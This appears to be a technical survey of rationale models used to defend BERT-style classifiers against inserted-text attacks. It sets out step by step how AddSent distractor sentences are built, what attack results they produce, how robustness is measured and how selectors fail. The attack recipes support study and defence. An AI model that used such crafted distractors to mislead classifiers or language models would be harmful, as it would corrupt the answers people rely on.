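# Rationale models that learn to ignore adversarial tokens, and how far they make BERT-style text classifiers more robust

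## Background: attacks that insert text, and how robustness to them is measured

A text classifier assigns a label to a text, such as "positive" to a beer review or "refuted" to a factual claim. From 2018 on, researchers commonly built such classifiers on BERT, a neural network Google released that year, or on RoBERTa, Facebook's retrained version of it. BERT splits the input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the whole input to compute a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. A small extra layer turns these vectors into a label, and training on labelled examples tunes the whole network to the task. When the task is to judge a claim or answer a question about a document, the model takes the claim or question and the document as one sequence, with a separator between them. An ordinary classifier of this kind is a full-context classifier, meaning that it takes the whole text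 as input, so any sentence in the text can change the label, whoever wrote it.

An attack on a classifier changes its input so that the output becomes wrong while the correct label stays the same. Some attacks alter the existing words, while inserted-text attacks leave them unchanged and add new ones. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) still makes this distinction, separating local edits, such as character swaps and token replacements, from the insertion of new content.

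Rationale models are a possible defence against inserted text. In these models, a selector network chooses part of the input, called the rationale, and a predictor network assigns a label from the rationale alone. Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola proposed a design of this kind in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016) so that a person could inspect the rationale and see what the prediction rested on. Chen, He and colleagues later considered its use against attacks in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* (2022). In their example, someone inserts "The tea looks horrible." into a favourable beer review, and a classifier that reads the full text switches to "negative". If the selector leaves out "horrible", the predictor never receives the word and the label doesn't change. In *Learning to Ignore Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained the selector to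 leave out inserted text. *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization* (2025) lists the usual demands on a rationale, which are that it should suffice for the classification and be sparse but made of connected fragments. An attack sentence can meet these demands, so training the selector to exclude inserted text may well be necessary.

### AddSent

Most of the experiments build on AddSent, an attack that Jia and Liang (2017) introduced in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. They designed it for SQuAD, a dataset of questions whose answers are spans of text in a Wikipedia paragraph. AddSent writes a sentence that resembles the question but doesn't answer it, and appends that sentence to the paragraph. One of their examples uses the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

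1. Alter the question. Nouns and adjectives give way to antonyms from WordNet, a dictionary database. Names and numbers give way to their nearest neighbours in GloVe, a table that places words with similar uses close together. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
2. Invent a fake answer. Jia and Liang sorted answers into 26 types and fixed one fake answer for each. The correct answer here is a proper noun, and the stock substitute for that type is "Central Park".
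3. Turn both into a statement. Roughly 50 hand-written grammar rules produce "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Have people correct it. Five crowdworkers each edit the sentence, and three more throw out any version that is ungrammatical or conflicts with the correct answer.

AddSent then tries every surviving version on the model and keeps the one that produces the worst answer. A milder variant, AddOneSent, picks a surviving version at random, so it needs no access to the model. If step 1 changes no word, or no version survives step 4, the paragraph stays unchanged.

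Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to factual claims. For example, the claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000" is false because the document gives the year as 1900. Step 1 changes the club to "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne" and the year to 1998. Steps 2 and 3 change almost nothing, because a claim has no separate answer to fake and is already a statement. The attack then inserts the sentence "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" partway through the document. This sentence is irrelevant to when Bayern was founded, but it repeats the frame of the claim almost word for word, with a German football name and a year close to 2000. A classifier that relies on such matches can therefore label the claim "supported".

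Jia and Liang ran AddSent against sixteen published models on 1,000 SQuAD examples. The models' average F1, a score out of 100 that gives part credit for partly right answers, fell from 75.4 to 36.4. In the four models they examined more closely, the wrong answer came from the inserted sentence in 96.6% of the failures. A cruder attack, AddAny, searches for the ten words that lower F1 the most, whether or not they are grammatical. It reduced the average F1 of those four models to 6.7.

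A score like 36.4 means little if the inserted sentences fool people too. Jia and Liang therefore tested crowdworkers, who scored 92.6 F1 on the original paragraphs and 79.5 under AddSent. AddSent exaggerates the human loss because it takes the worst outcome among up to five versions, and people occasionally make mistakes on any text. Only 27.3% of the new human errors came from the inserted sentence. AddOneSent is the fairer test. On it, people scored 89.2, a loss of 3.4 points, while the sixteen models averaged 46.6, a loss of almost 29.

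Jia and Liang concluded that reading models are too stable. Image classifiers have the opposite weakness, since noise that no person would notice can change their output. "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881" state different facts, yet a reading model treats them as nearly the same. Changing one word of a long question leaves many matching words, and consistent with this, models failed more often on long questions. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7% of one system's successes but only 11.8% of its failures. Making a model less sensitive to small changes, the natural remedy for oversensitivity, therefore doesn't help here. Either the model has to draw finer distinctions or something has to remove the inserted sentence first.

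All sixteen models predate BERT. Later models do better, but these attacks still lower their scores. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, a BERT model scored 86.4 F1 on clean SQuAD, 71.2 under AddOneSent and 62.8 under AddSent. In *Adversarial Question Answering Robustness*, Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh (2026) tested ELECTRA-base, a network about the size of BERT. It gave exactly correct answers to 85.46% of questions on clean SQuAD and 68.90% under AddSent.

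Much larger models show the same weakness to text that resembles the question. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting material to eleven benchmarks. The average score of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a Google reasoning model from 2025, fell from 77.8 to 70.8 with a random document in the input and to 48.0 with a distractor written to fit the question. The effect varied widely between benchmarks, and the average is a harmonic mean, which a few low scores pull down. With the tailored distractor, the score fell by 4.5 points on AIME25, a set of competition mathematics problems, and from 84 to 33 on MultihopRAG, where the model has to combine facts from several documents.

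### Later variants of the attack

Jia and Liang always put the sentence at the end of the paragraph. A model that they retrained on such examples seems to have learned little more than to ignore the last sentence and the stock fake answers, so position matters when training a defence. Zhang and colleagues insert the sentence at a random place in the document. Inserting it only at the beginning or only at the end gave similar results. For MultiRC and FEVER, they had no crowdworkers and used the raw output of the rules, including grammar mistakes. For SQuAD, they could test on the sentences that Jia and Liang's crowdworkers had rewritten and approved.

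An ordinary BERT model on SQuAD did worse with the raw sentences (an F1 of 48.7) than with the versions people had rewritten (62.8). Zhang and colleagues suspect that the raw sentences mirror the grammar of the question more closely, while the rewrites fit the document better and the question less well. If so, the lower score is another example of overstability.

Chen and colleagues wanted to compare different architectures on equal terms, so none of their attacks uses any access to the model, and none of the attack text appears in training. They insert one of three things, either before the first sentence or after the last, and average the two results:

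- a random sequence of words from the task's vocabulary;
- an arbitrary sentence from Wikipedia, for instance about Sonic the Hedgehog;
- a sentence tailored to the input.

For claims and questions, the tailored sentence is written using the AddSent method. "Jennifer Lopez was married" becomes "Jason Bourne was unmarried", and a question about where Super Bowl 50 took place yields "The Champ Bowl 40 took place in Chicago." Reviews have no question to imitate, so Chen and colleagues fill in a template with an irrelevant object and an adjective of the opposite sentiment, as in "The tea looks fabulous" for a negative beer review. The random words and the Wikipedia sentences lowered scores by only about 1 to 2 points, for both full-context classifiers and rationale models, so the tailored sentences are better for telling good defences from bad.

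All of this assumes that the attack leaves the correct label unchanged. There is decent evidence of this for AddSent, since Jia and Liang read 100 failures of one model and found only one where the added sentence could pass for an answer to the question. Nobody filtered Zhang and colleagues' attacks on MultiRC and FEVER for changed labels. *DecisionRobust* (2026), a benchmark for models that make decisions, reports attack success both over all attacked inputs and over only those that keep their reference label, because the rate over all inputs can overstate the damage.

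*Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) may be a case of the problem. Its distractors copy the wording of the evidence sentence and change only the number. Accuracy was 67% with one such distractor and 33% with two, over 15 trials each. But if the sentences really are identical except for the number, a person probably couldn't tell which one to believe, and guessing would give 50% with one distractor and 33% with two. Distractors with a different label, such as "backup code", did not reduce accuracy.

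### The five datasets

Chen and colleagues use all five of the following datasets, and Zhang and colleagues use the first three.

- FEVER: decide whether a passage supports or refutes a claim. Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), in *FEVER*, made 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia.
- MultiRC: decide whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true or false. Khashabi, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2018), in *Looking Beyond the Surface*, wrote the questions so that answering them takes several sentences of the passage.
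- SQuAD: find the answer to a question in a paragraph. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, collected 107,785 questions on 536 Wikipedia articles.
- Beer: decide whether a review from the site BeerAdvocate is positive or negative about a beer's appearance.
- Hotel: decide whether a TripAdvisor review is positive or negative about a hotel's cleanliness.

A SQuAD model has to return a span, a run of words copied from the paragraph, whereas models for the other four datasets output one of two labels. An inserted sentence can do more harm in SQuAD because it supplies a ready-made wrong span. SQuAD paragraphs are also short, averaging about 120 tokens in Zhang and colleagues' figures against 336 for MultiRC and FEVER, so one added sentence makes up a larger part of the input.

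The versions of FEVER and MultiRC used here come from *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), which adapted them for research on rationales. It dropped FEVER's third label, "not enough information", and turned each MultiRC answer into a separate true-or-false example. Both datasets include evidence marked by human annotators. SQuAD does not, so Chen and colleagues use the sentence that contains the answer instead.

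Rationale models are traditionally tested on the beer data. Jasmijn Bastings, Wilker Aziz and Ivan Titov describe it in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (2019) as 220,000 reviews with separate ratings for several aspects of each beer. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (2025) still treats it as the field's most important benchmark and uses the hotel reviews as a supplement.

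### Clean score, attacked score and the gap between them

Let $D$ be the test set, $x$ an input with correct output $y$, $M(x)$ the model's output and $A(x)$ the same input with attack text inserted. A function $f$ scores each output. For the four classification datasets $f$ is 1 for a correct label and 0 for a wrong one, and its average is the accuracy. For SQuAD it is span F1. If $p$ is the share of the predicted words that belong to the correct answer and $r$ the share of the correct answer's words that the prediction contains, then

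$$F_1 = \frac{2pr}{p+r}.$$

A model that returns "Denver Broncos" where the correct answer is "Broncos" has $p = 1/2$ and $r = 1$, which makes 0.67. The scores that matter for robustness are then

$$\text{clean score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} f(M(x),y), \qquad \text{attacked score} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} f(M(A(x)),y),$$

$$\text{clean-attacked gap} = \text{clean score} - \text{attacked score}.$$

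Ranking defences by the gap alone can be badly misleading. Suppose classifier P scores 90 on clean inputs and 75 on attacked ones, a gap of 15, while classifier Q scores 76 and 73, a gap of 3. By this measure Q looks five times as robust, but its gap is small because its clean score is already low. Q gets more of the attacked inputs wrong than P does, and far more of the clean ones.

Something close to this happened when Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh retrained a small ELECTRA model on a mixture of 70% clean and 30% attacked examples. Before retraining, the model answered 78.16% of the clean questions and 53.99% of the attacked ones exactly right, a gap of about 24 points. Afterwards, it answered 50.19% and 50.90% exactly right, so the gap had almost disappeared even though the model did worse on both kinds of question.

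A gap can even be clearly negative. Zhang and colleagues trained a BERT model on SQuAD with attacked examples added, and it scored 86.0 on clean paragraphs and 93.3 on paragraphs with raw AddSent sentences. They attribute the higher score to the fake answer revealing what kind of phrase the correct answer is.

Averages have another blind spot. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put 10,000 tokens of meaningless made-up words in front of benchmark questions. For each question $i$ they estimated the change $\Delta_i$ in the probability of a correct answer, and beside the ordinary average they computed

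$$\text{instability} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |\Delta_i|,$$

in which gains and losses no longer cancel. The average for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved by at most 0.9 points on any of four benchmarks. But on a set of graduate-level science questions its instability was 4.9 points, and its accuracy on the worst-affected tenth of the questions fell by 12.2. Mistral-Large-3 lost only 3.0 points on average on the same set and 53.2 on its worst tenth. A clean-attacked gap near zero is thus compatible with a fair number of individual answers changing in both directions.

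### What the selector lets through

For a rationale model it is also possible to check whether the selector did its job. The selector's output is a mask $z$, a list of zeros and ones, one per token or per sentence, and the predictor gets only the positions marked 1. Write $x_{\text{adv}}$ for the inserted text and $z \odot A(x)$ for what remains of the attacked input once the mask is on it. Chen and colleagues define

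$$\text{attack capture rate} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \frac{|x_{\text{adv}} \cap (z \odot A(x))|}{|x_{\text{adv}}|}.$$

This rate is the share of the inserted text that the selector passes to the predictor, and 0 is best. When the selector works on whole sentences, each example contributes either 0 or 1, so a rate of 0.3 means that the attack sentence got through in 30% of the inputs. When it works on single words, a low rate can be misleading. If a selector passes on only "horrible" from the inserted sentence "The tea looks horrible", that example counts as 0.25, which is fairly good, even though "horrible" is the harmful word. A selector that passes on nothing scores 0, so Zhang and colleagues also report how much of the original text their selectors keep.

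Gold rationale F1 compares the rationale with the evidence that people marked. With $R$ for the set of tokens or sentences in the rationale and $E$ for the marked set,

$$\text{gold rationale } F_1 = \frac{2\,|R \cap E|}{|R| + |E|}.$$

If annotators marked two sentences and the selector picks four, including both of those, the score is $4/6$, or 0.67. If an attacker then inserts a sentence and the selector picks it, the score drops to 0.33 when it replaces a marked sentence but stays at 0.67 when it replaces an unmarked one. In the second case, only the attack capture rate shows that the selector picked the inserted sentence.

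A score of 1 is not a realistic target either. When DeYoung and colleagues had several people mark the same documents, the annotators reached an F1 of about 0.75 for MultiRC and about 0.87 for FEVER, though the FEVER figure comes from only 24 documents.

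## How the selector and the predictor work together

A rationale model handles an input in two passes. The selector reads all of it and decides what to keep, and the predictor then classifies what is left. Chen and colleagues use a separate BERT network for each. Their selector takes the claim and the document together and computes a vector for every token. To select whole sentences, it joins the vectors of a sentence's first and last tokens into one vector $h_i$. To select single words, it uses each token's own vector. A linear layer then turns $h_i$ into a score,

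$$s_i = w^\top h_i + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are weights that training adjusts. The sigmoid function $\sigma(s_i) = 1/(1+e^{-s_i})$ turns the score into a probability $p_i$ between 0 and 1.

This example uses the false claim "FC Bayern Munich was founded in 2000", a document of five sentences, and invented scores. On FEVER, Chen and colleagues have the selector keep 40% of the sentences, so it keeps two here.

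| Sentence | Score $s_i$ | Probability $p_i$ | Mask $z_i$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Bayern has won nine of the last 13 titles. | 0.4 | 0.60 | 1 |
| 2. Eleven football players founded the club in 1900. | 2.2 | 0.90 | 1 |
| 3. It has traditional local rivalries. | −1.0 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 4. It won the European Cup three times in a row. | −0.5 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 5. The team plays in red. | −1.5 | 0.18 | 0 |

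The predictor receives the claim and the first two sentences. Suppose it gives the correct label, "refuted", a probability of 0.92. The prediction loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, $-\ln 0.92 \approx 0.08$, and training adjusts the weights to reduce this loss.

The predictor has to encode the selected words from scratch rather than reuse the selector's vectors. BERT computes the vector for a word such as "1900" from the whole input, so if the document contains an attack sentence, that vector includes information from it.

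Chen and colleagues base the share of text that the selector keeps on the length of the evidence that people marked. They use 40% for FEVER, 20% for MultiRC, 70% for SQuAD, 10% for the beer reviews and 15% for the hotel reviews. At 70%, the selector can filter out little of the SQuAD text. If an attacker adds a sentence to a five-sentence paragraph, the selector keeps four of the six sentences, so it leaves out the attack sentence only if it ranks it fifth or sixth.

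### Why a yes-or-no mask is hard to train

Neural networks are trained using derivatives, which measure how much the loss would change if each weight moved a little. The selector's weights affect the prediction loss only through the mask, and small changes in the weights rarely change the mask. If the score of sentence 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.41, the mask stays the same and so does the loss. The derivative is therefore zero, and the selector learns nothing. When one sentence's score overtakes another's, the mask changes abruptly and the derivative is undefined.

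The average loss over all possible masks, weighted by their probabilities, changes smoothly with the scores. A document of five sentences has only 32 sentence masks, so this average would be easy to compute. But a document of 336 tokens, the average length in MultiRC, has about $10^{101}$ token masks.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* estimates the average from a few sampled masks. Its task was to predict beer ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, and each mask $z$ has the cost

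$$\text{cost}(z,x,y) = (\hat y - y)^2 + \lambda_1 \sum_t z_t + \lambda_2 \sum_t |z_t - z_{t-1}|,$$

shown here for a single rating. The first term is the squared difference between the predicted rating $\hat y$ and the true rating $y$. The second counts the selected words, and the third counts the places where the selection starts or stops. The masks (0,1,1,1,0) and (1,0,1,0,1) both select three words, but the first has two such places and the second has four, so the third term favours phrases over scattered words. The weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much brevity and continuity matter.

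With $\theta$ for the selector's weights and $p(z \mid x)$ for the probability of a mask, the derivative of the expected cost is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta}\,\mathbb{E}[\text{cost}] = \mathbb{E}\!\left[\text{cost}(z,x,y)\,\frac{\partial \log p(z\mid x)}{\partial\theta}\right].$$

The right-hand side is an average over masks that the selector produces, so we can estimate it from a few samples without differentiating through the mask. In reinforcement learning, this method is called REINFORCE.

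The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. Suppose the selector picks a word with probability 0.6, and the loss is 1.0 with the word and 1.1 without it, so the word's score should rise. The derivative of the log probability with respect to the score is 0.4 if the word is in the sample and −0.6 if it isn't. A single sample gives either $0.4 \times 1.0 = 0.40$ or $-0.6 \times 1.1 = -0.66$, while the true average is −0.024. Training lowers the score when the estimate is positive, so the 60% of samples that include the word move the score in the wrong direction.

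When Guerreiro and Martins (2021) retrained this kind of model in *SPECTRA*, it tended to select either the whole text or nothing, so they had to fix the length of the rationale at test time. Even then, the version that selects one continuous stretch of text had F1 scores on hotel reviews ranging from 0.34 to 0.72 across five runs that differed only in their random seed.

### VIB: sampling with a target length

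Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, also found REINFORCE unstable. In their model, which Chen and colleagues call VIB (variational information bottleneck), the mask is soft during training. It still involves chance, but the chance comes from outside the network. The method, Gumbel-Softmax, adds random noise to the score and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1:

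$$\tilde z_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i} + g_i - g_i'}{\tau}\right).$$

Here $g_i$ and $g_i'$ are two random draws from the Gumbel distribution, and $\tau$ is a temperature, which Paranjape and colleagues set to 0.7. The expression $\log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$ is just the score $s_i$ again. (They print a shorter formula with $\log p_i$ and one noise term. Taken literally, it would lift a sentence with $p_i = 0.9$ above one half only 59% of the time. The form with two noise terms does so 90% of the time, as it should.)

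Sentence 1 has a score of 0.4, so a noise difference of 0.5 gives $\tilde z_1 = \sigma(0.9/0.7) = 0.78$, and a noise difference of −1 gives 0.30. Once the noise is drawn, the mask value rises smoothly with the score, so the derivative exists and the selector can learn from the predictor's errors. Lower temperatures push the mask values closer to 0 and 1.

The loss has two parts:

$$\ell_{\text{VIB}}(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p(z\mid x)}\big[-\log q(y\mid z\odot x)\big] + \beta\sum_i \text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\pi).$$

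In the first part, $q(y \mid z\odot x)$ is the probability that the predictor gives to the correct label $y$ when it sees only the masked input, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over sampled masks. In the second, $\pi$ is the share of the text that the selector should keep, $\beta$ is a weight (1 in their experiments), and

$$\text{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\pi) = p_i\log\frac{p_i}{\pi} + (1-p_i)\log\frac{1-p_i}{1-\pi}$$

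measures how far the selection probability of sentence $i$ is from $\pi$. With $\pi = 0.4$, this penalty is 0.55 for sentence 2, whose probability is 0.90, and 0.08 for sentence 1. It is almost zero for sentence 4, at 0.38. A selector that treats all sentences alike pays no penalty, so training moves a probability far from $\pi$ only if that lowers the prediction loss by enough.

The loss is based on the information bottleneck, the idea of keeping as little of the input as possible while still being able to predict the label. The penalty achieves this only indirectly. As Paranjape and colleagues point out, it makes the mask depend less on the input, but a mask of all ones doesn't depend on the input either, and it removes nothing. The rationale stays short because $\pi$ is low. This control works well in practice. On MultiRC, with a target of 25%, their selector kept 26% of the sentences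 on average, while a selector with a penalty on the number of sentences kept 11%.

At test time, instead of sampling, the model ranks the sentences by $p_i$ and keeps the top share $\pi$, even if fewer sentences are relevant. This is a weakness under attack. If the model must keep two sentences but only one bears on the claim, it also keeps the highest-ranked of the others, and an AddSent sentence that repeats the claim's wording has a good chance of being chosen.

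### SPECTRA: a constrained mask without sampling

Guerreiro and Martins do away with chance altogether. Their selector computes the mask as the solution of a small optimisation problem:

$$\hat z = \arg\max_{z\in[0,1]^n,\ \sum_i z_i\le B}\ \Big(\sum_i s_i z_i + \sum_i r_{i,i+1}\,z_i z_{i+1} - \tfrac12\sum_i z_i^2\Big),$$

$$\ell_{\text{SPECTRA}}(x,y) = -\log q(y\mid \hat z\odot x).$$

Here $n$ is the number of tokens or sentences, and $B$ is the budget, the maximum sum of the mask values. The first sum rewards selecting tokens or sentences with high scores. The second adds a bonus $r_{i,i+1}$ when two neighbours are both in the rationale, which favours continuous text. The squared term makes the solution change gradually with the scores. The loss needs no separate length penalty because the budget already limits length.

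Without the bonus for neighbours, each mask value equals the sentence's score, cut off at 0 and 1, as long as the total stays within the budget. If the total were too high, the solver would lower all scores by the same amount until it fitted. The five scores above give the mask (0.4, 1, 0, 0, 0), which adds up to 1.4 and fits a budget of 2. When the score of sentence 1 rises from 0.40 to 0.41, its mask value rises by the same amount, so the derivative is exact and noise-free. The mask values of sentences 3 to 5 stay at 0 when their scores change slightly.

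This works only if the mask values can be anywhere between 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues state the problem with only 0 and 1 allowed, which would bring back the original difficulty.

SPECTRA's F1 score on hotel reviews averaged 0.91 over five runs, ranging from 0.90 to 0.92. Sampling can do about as well with careful tuning. The sampling-based model of Bastings, Aziz and Titov averaged 0.90 on the same data, although in some runs on other datasets it selected nothing.

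SPECTRA's budget is an upper limit, so unlike VIB, SPECTRA doesn't have to include a poor sentence to reach a set number. But an attack sentence with a score of 0.2 would still reach the predictor at a fifth of its full weight.

### Zhang and colleagues' choices

Zhang and colleagues could use a simpler mask because their selector learns from labels for individual tokens, such as which ones came from the attack, as well as from the predictor. During training, they apply a sigmoid to each token's score and multiply the token's vector by the result, without sampling or solving an optimisation problem. At test time, they convert the sigmoid values to zeros and ones.

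The soft mask creates a mismatch between training and testing. A token with a mask value of 0.3 reaches the predictor at 30% of its strength in training but, presumably, not at all in testing. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a partly masked word has no natural interpretation in BERT, but they kept the soft mask because it worked better when they trained on attacks.

One way to hide a token completely is to multiply its vector by zero. Another is to replace the token with [MASK], the placeholder for hidden words in BERT's original training. The placeholder has the advantage of appearing many times in that training, which didn't include vectors of zeros. Zhang and colleagues tried both methods, along with joint and separate training of the two networks and several weights for the length penalty. For each model they kept the combination that scored best on clean development data, but they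 don't report which masking method it used. Paranjape and colleagues instead block the removed sentences in every layer of BERT's attention mechanism, through which tokens exchange information.

The claim or question always stays visible. Both groups set its mask to 1 because the predictor needs it to classify the document. As a result, the selector can't filter out anything an attacker puts into the claim or question.

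Zhang and colleagues trained the predictor on full texts before connecting it to the selector, which made training more stable and helped prevent it from collapsing. An untrained predictor gives the selector arbitrary feedback, and the two can then converge on a bad solution.

This design roughly doubles the size of the model. The BERT version has 220 million parameters, and training it on SQuAD took about 4 hours on one graphics card, compared with 2.5 hours for an ordinary BERT classifier.

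### Two ways in which inserted text can still do harm

Suppose an attacker adds "DYNAMO Leverkusen Cologne was founded in 1998" to the Bayern document. The selector still keeps two sentences, since 40% of six is 2.4. If the new sentence gets a score of 1.5, it replaces sentence 1 and passes the mask with sentence 2. The predictor then receives both the real founding date and a misleading one, and it may go wrong just as a full-context classifier would.

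The attack can also succeed even when the mask removes the inserted sentence. The selector computes every score from the whole input, so the inserted sentence can change the other sentences' scores. Suppose it gets a score of −2 but lowers the score of sentence 2 from 2.2 to −0.8. The selector now keeps sentences 1 and 4, about titles and the European Cup, and the predictor has to guess without the evidence in sentence 2.

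Text outside the rationale can affect the prediction by affecting the mask. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* says rationale models have the unique advantage of guaranteeing that this text contributes nothing to the prediction, but that guarantee holds only once the mask is fixed.

Chen and colleagues' results for VIB on FEVER suggest that both problems matter. They sorted the attacked inputs by what the selector had kept, with the attack sentence at the start of the document:

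| In the rationale | Share of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Marked evidence, no attack sentence | 32% | 91.1 |
| Marked evidence and attack sentence | 34% | 83.3 |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7 |
| Attack sentence, no marked evidence | 22% | 73.6 |

When the rationale contains the evidence, performance is about 8 points lower if it also contains the attack sentence. When the rationale misses the evidence, performance is about 13 points lower, even if it leaves out the attack sentence. But these are different inputs, and the ones where the selector misses the evidence may be harder. VIB also misses evidence in clean documents, so the attack doesn't cause all of these misses.

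*Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models* (2024) gives a more direct example. Zhang, Kong and colleagues, a different group from the one that trained selectors to ignore attacks, added "the tea looks horrible." to a beer review, and the selector picked "tea", "smell" and "grain". The prediction changed from correct to incorrect even though the selector hadn't picked "horrible", so keeping the harmful word away from the predictor isn't always enough. In another example, the meaningless phrase "yet coincidentally first as given" left the prediction correct but led the selector to choose an obviously wrong rationale.

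Inserted text may also have a smaller effect. Chen and colleagues note that it moves the original sentences to new positions, which could confuse the predictor even if the mask hides every word of the attack.

### Degeneration

Even when no one attacks the model, the rationale isn't guaranteed to contain real evidence. The selector and predictor train together for accuracy, and they can become accurate with a rationale that means nothing to a person. Researchers call this degeneration.

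*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, by Wei Liu and co-workers, gives an example that they admit is cherry-picked. The selector picked only a full stop from a long review that was positive about a beer's appearance, and the predictor correctly answered "positive".

The selector reads the whole review, so it can encode its own prediction of the label in the tokens it selects. Suppose it selects a full stop in 90% of positive reviews and a comma in the other 10%, and does the reverse for negative reviews. Nearly every review contains both marks, so the presence of either is not evidence about the label. But if there are equally many positive and negative reviews, a full stop in the rationale appears with a positive label 90% of the time. The predictor learns this code, its success rewards the selector for using it, and the code becomes more reliable. In symbols, a pattern $T$ can be independent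 of the label $Y$ in the data, so that $P(Y \mid T) = P(Y)$, and still predict the label once a selector $g$ has chosen when to show it, so that $P(Y \mid T, g) \neq P(Y)$.

A degenerate model is useless as a defence. Its selector in effect classifies the full text and encodes the label in its choice of tokens, and the predictor only decodes that label. If an inserted sentence changes the selector's classification, the predictor's output changes too, and this can happen even when the attack capture rate is zero.

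Liu and colleagues tested how easily a predictor picks up meaningless patterns. They trained a selector only to keep about 10% of each review, without using the label. A predictor trained on these fragments reached about 95% accuracy on the training data. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58% on the same fragments, so they contained little real sentiment. However, the first predictor did much worse on new reviews, so it had probably memorised much of the training set. The experiment shows that a predictor can fit noise, which is how degeneration starts, but nothing in this selector's training encouraged it to develop a code.

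Their other test is more convincing. They trained an "attacker", a second selector that picks words already in a review to make the predictor give the opposite label. If the predictor relies on full stops, the attacker can pick a full stop from a negative review and make the predictor answer "positive". The attacker succeeded very often against an ordinary rationale model.

The remedy follows from the test. While the attacker looks for such patterns, the predictor gets an extra training goal, which is to answer 50:50 whenever it sees the attacker's selection $z_a$:

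$$\text{attacker:}\ \min\ -\log q(1-y\mid z_a\odot x), \qquad \text{predictor:}\ \min\ -\tfrac12\log q(0\mid z_a\odot x) - \tfrac12\log q(1\mid z_a\odot x).$$

Here $y$ is 0 or 1, so $1-y$ is the wrong label. The predictor trains on the normal rationales at the same time. With this addition, the attacker's success rate fell to around 50%, close to chance.

The predictor does not learn to ignore genuine sentiment words such as "horrible", even though reviews often mix praise and criticism and the attacker could pick out real words of the opposite sentiment. Words of praise are more common in positive reviews. Even if they were equally common in both kinds of review, the predictor would be trained on them with the target 1 half the time and 0.5 the other half, and its output would settle at 0.75. It would therefore still treat them as praise, and the same applies to criticism. For the same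 reason, the method offers little protection against "The tea looks horrible." The predictor is supposed to react to "horrible", so only the selector can keep it out.

Other remedies give the predictor, or an additional network, some knowledge of the full text so that the predictor can't come to rely on arbitrary signals from the selector. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution Matching for Rationalization*, train the model so that rationales and full texts produce similar internal features and similar outputs, which a full stop alone would not do. In a method called FR, the selector and predictor share one encoder, the network that turns words into vectors. Another method, DR, trains the two at different speeds. Zhang and colleagues applied the same idea in their defence by training the predictor on full texts first.

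None of these methods has solved the problem for BERT. When FR selected about 10% of each review, its rationales for beer appearance matched the human ones with an F1 of 50.8 using a small recurrent network, but only 26.4 using BERT. Adding the attacker raised these scores to 57.7 and 33.6. These results all come from a single random seed, but BERT's rationales were much worse both with and without the attacker, and the defence is meant for BERT-style models.

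### Incomplete rationales and false cues

Even a rationale that contains real evidence may also contain considerable noise. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Free from MMI*, trace this to the training goal, maximum mutual information (MMI), which means choosing the rationale that best predicts the label. Their example is the comment "The food is very delicious, and I like it very much." Either half is enough to show that the comment is positive. Once the selector has found one half, adding the other barely improves the prediction, so the derivative is close to zero and the selector gets almost no training signal. Similarly, if a rationale is 80% evidence and 20% noise, training does little to replace the noise. The selector may well let inserted text through as a result, since training never required it to remove the last irrelevant words.

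Liu and colleagues instead train the selector to maximise the length of the rationale's vector, because a trained network tends to turn input with familiar features into long vectors and unfamiliar input into vectors close to zero. They report better rationales than with the usual goal on four text datasets and one graph dataset. This would probably not help against AddSent, because its sentences consist of the kind of features that a fact-checking model has learned to use.

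The selector can also pick up false cues that are already in the data. In the beer reviews, for example, the ratings for different aspects of the same beer have an average correlation of 0.64, so a model that should judge appearance can do quite well by selecting sentences about taste. Some methods address this by training on several subsets of the data and keeping only cues that predict the label equally well in all of them. Others look for a rationale that, once known, makes the rest of the text uninformative about the label.

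For inserted text, the most important cue of this kind is resemblance to the claim. Paranjape and colleagues found that their model used this cue even without an attack. Given the claim "Unforced labor is a reason for human trafficking" and a passage that mentions forced labour, the model predicted "supported", probably because it treated "unforced" and "forced" as equivalent. In every subset of ordinary training data, the sentence most similar to the claim is usually the evidence. The remedies for false cues therefore give no training signal against this one, and training only on clean text doesn't teach a selector to reject sentences generated by AddSent.

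## What selection achieves without training on attacks

A selector might leave out many attack sentences without training on attacks, because it keeps only part of the input. Chen and colleagues tested this by comparing VIB and SPECTRA with a full-context BERT classifier on all five datasets. They trained every model without attacks and kept the version of each that did best on clean development data. They did not test attacks that use a model's gradients to search for harmful words, since those would probably break all the models.

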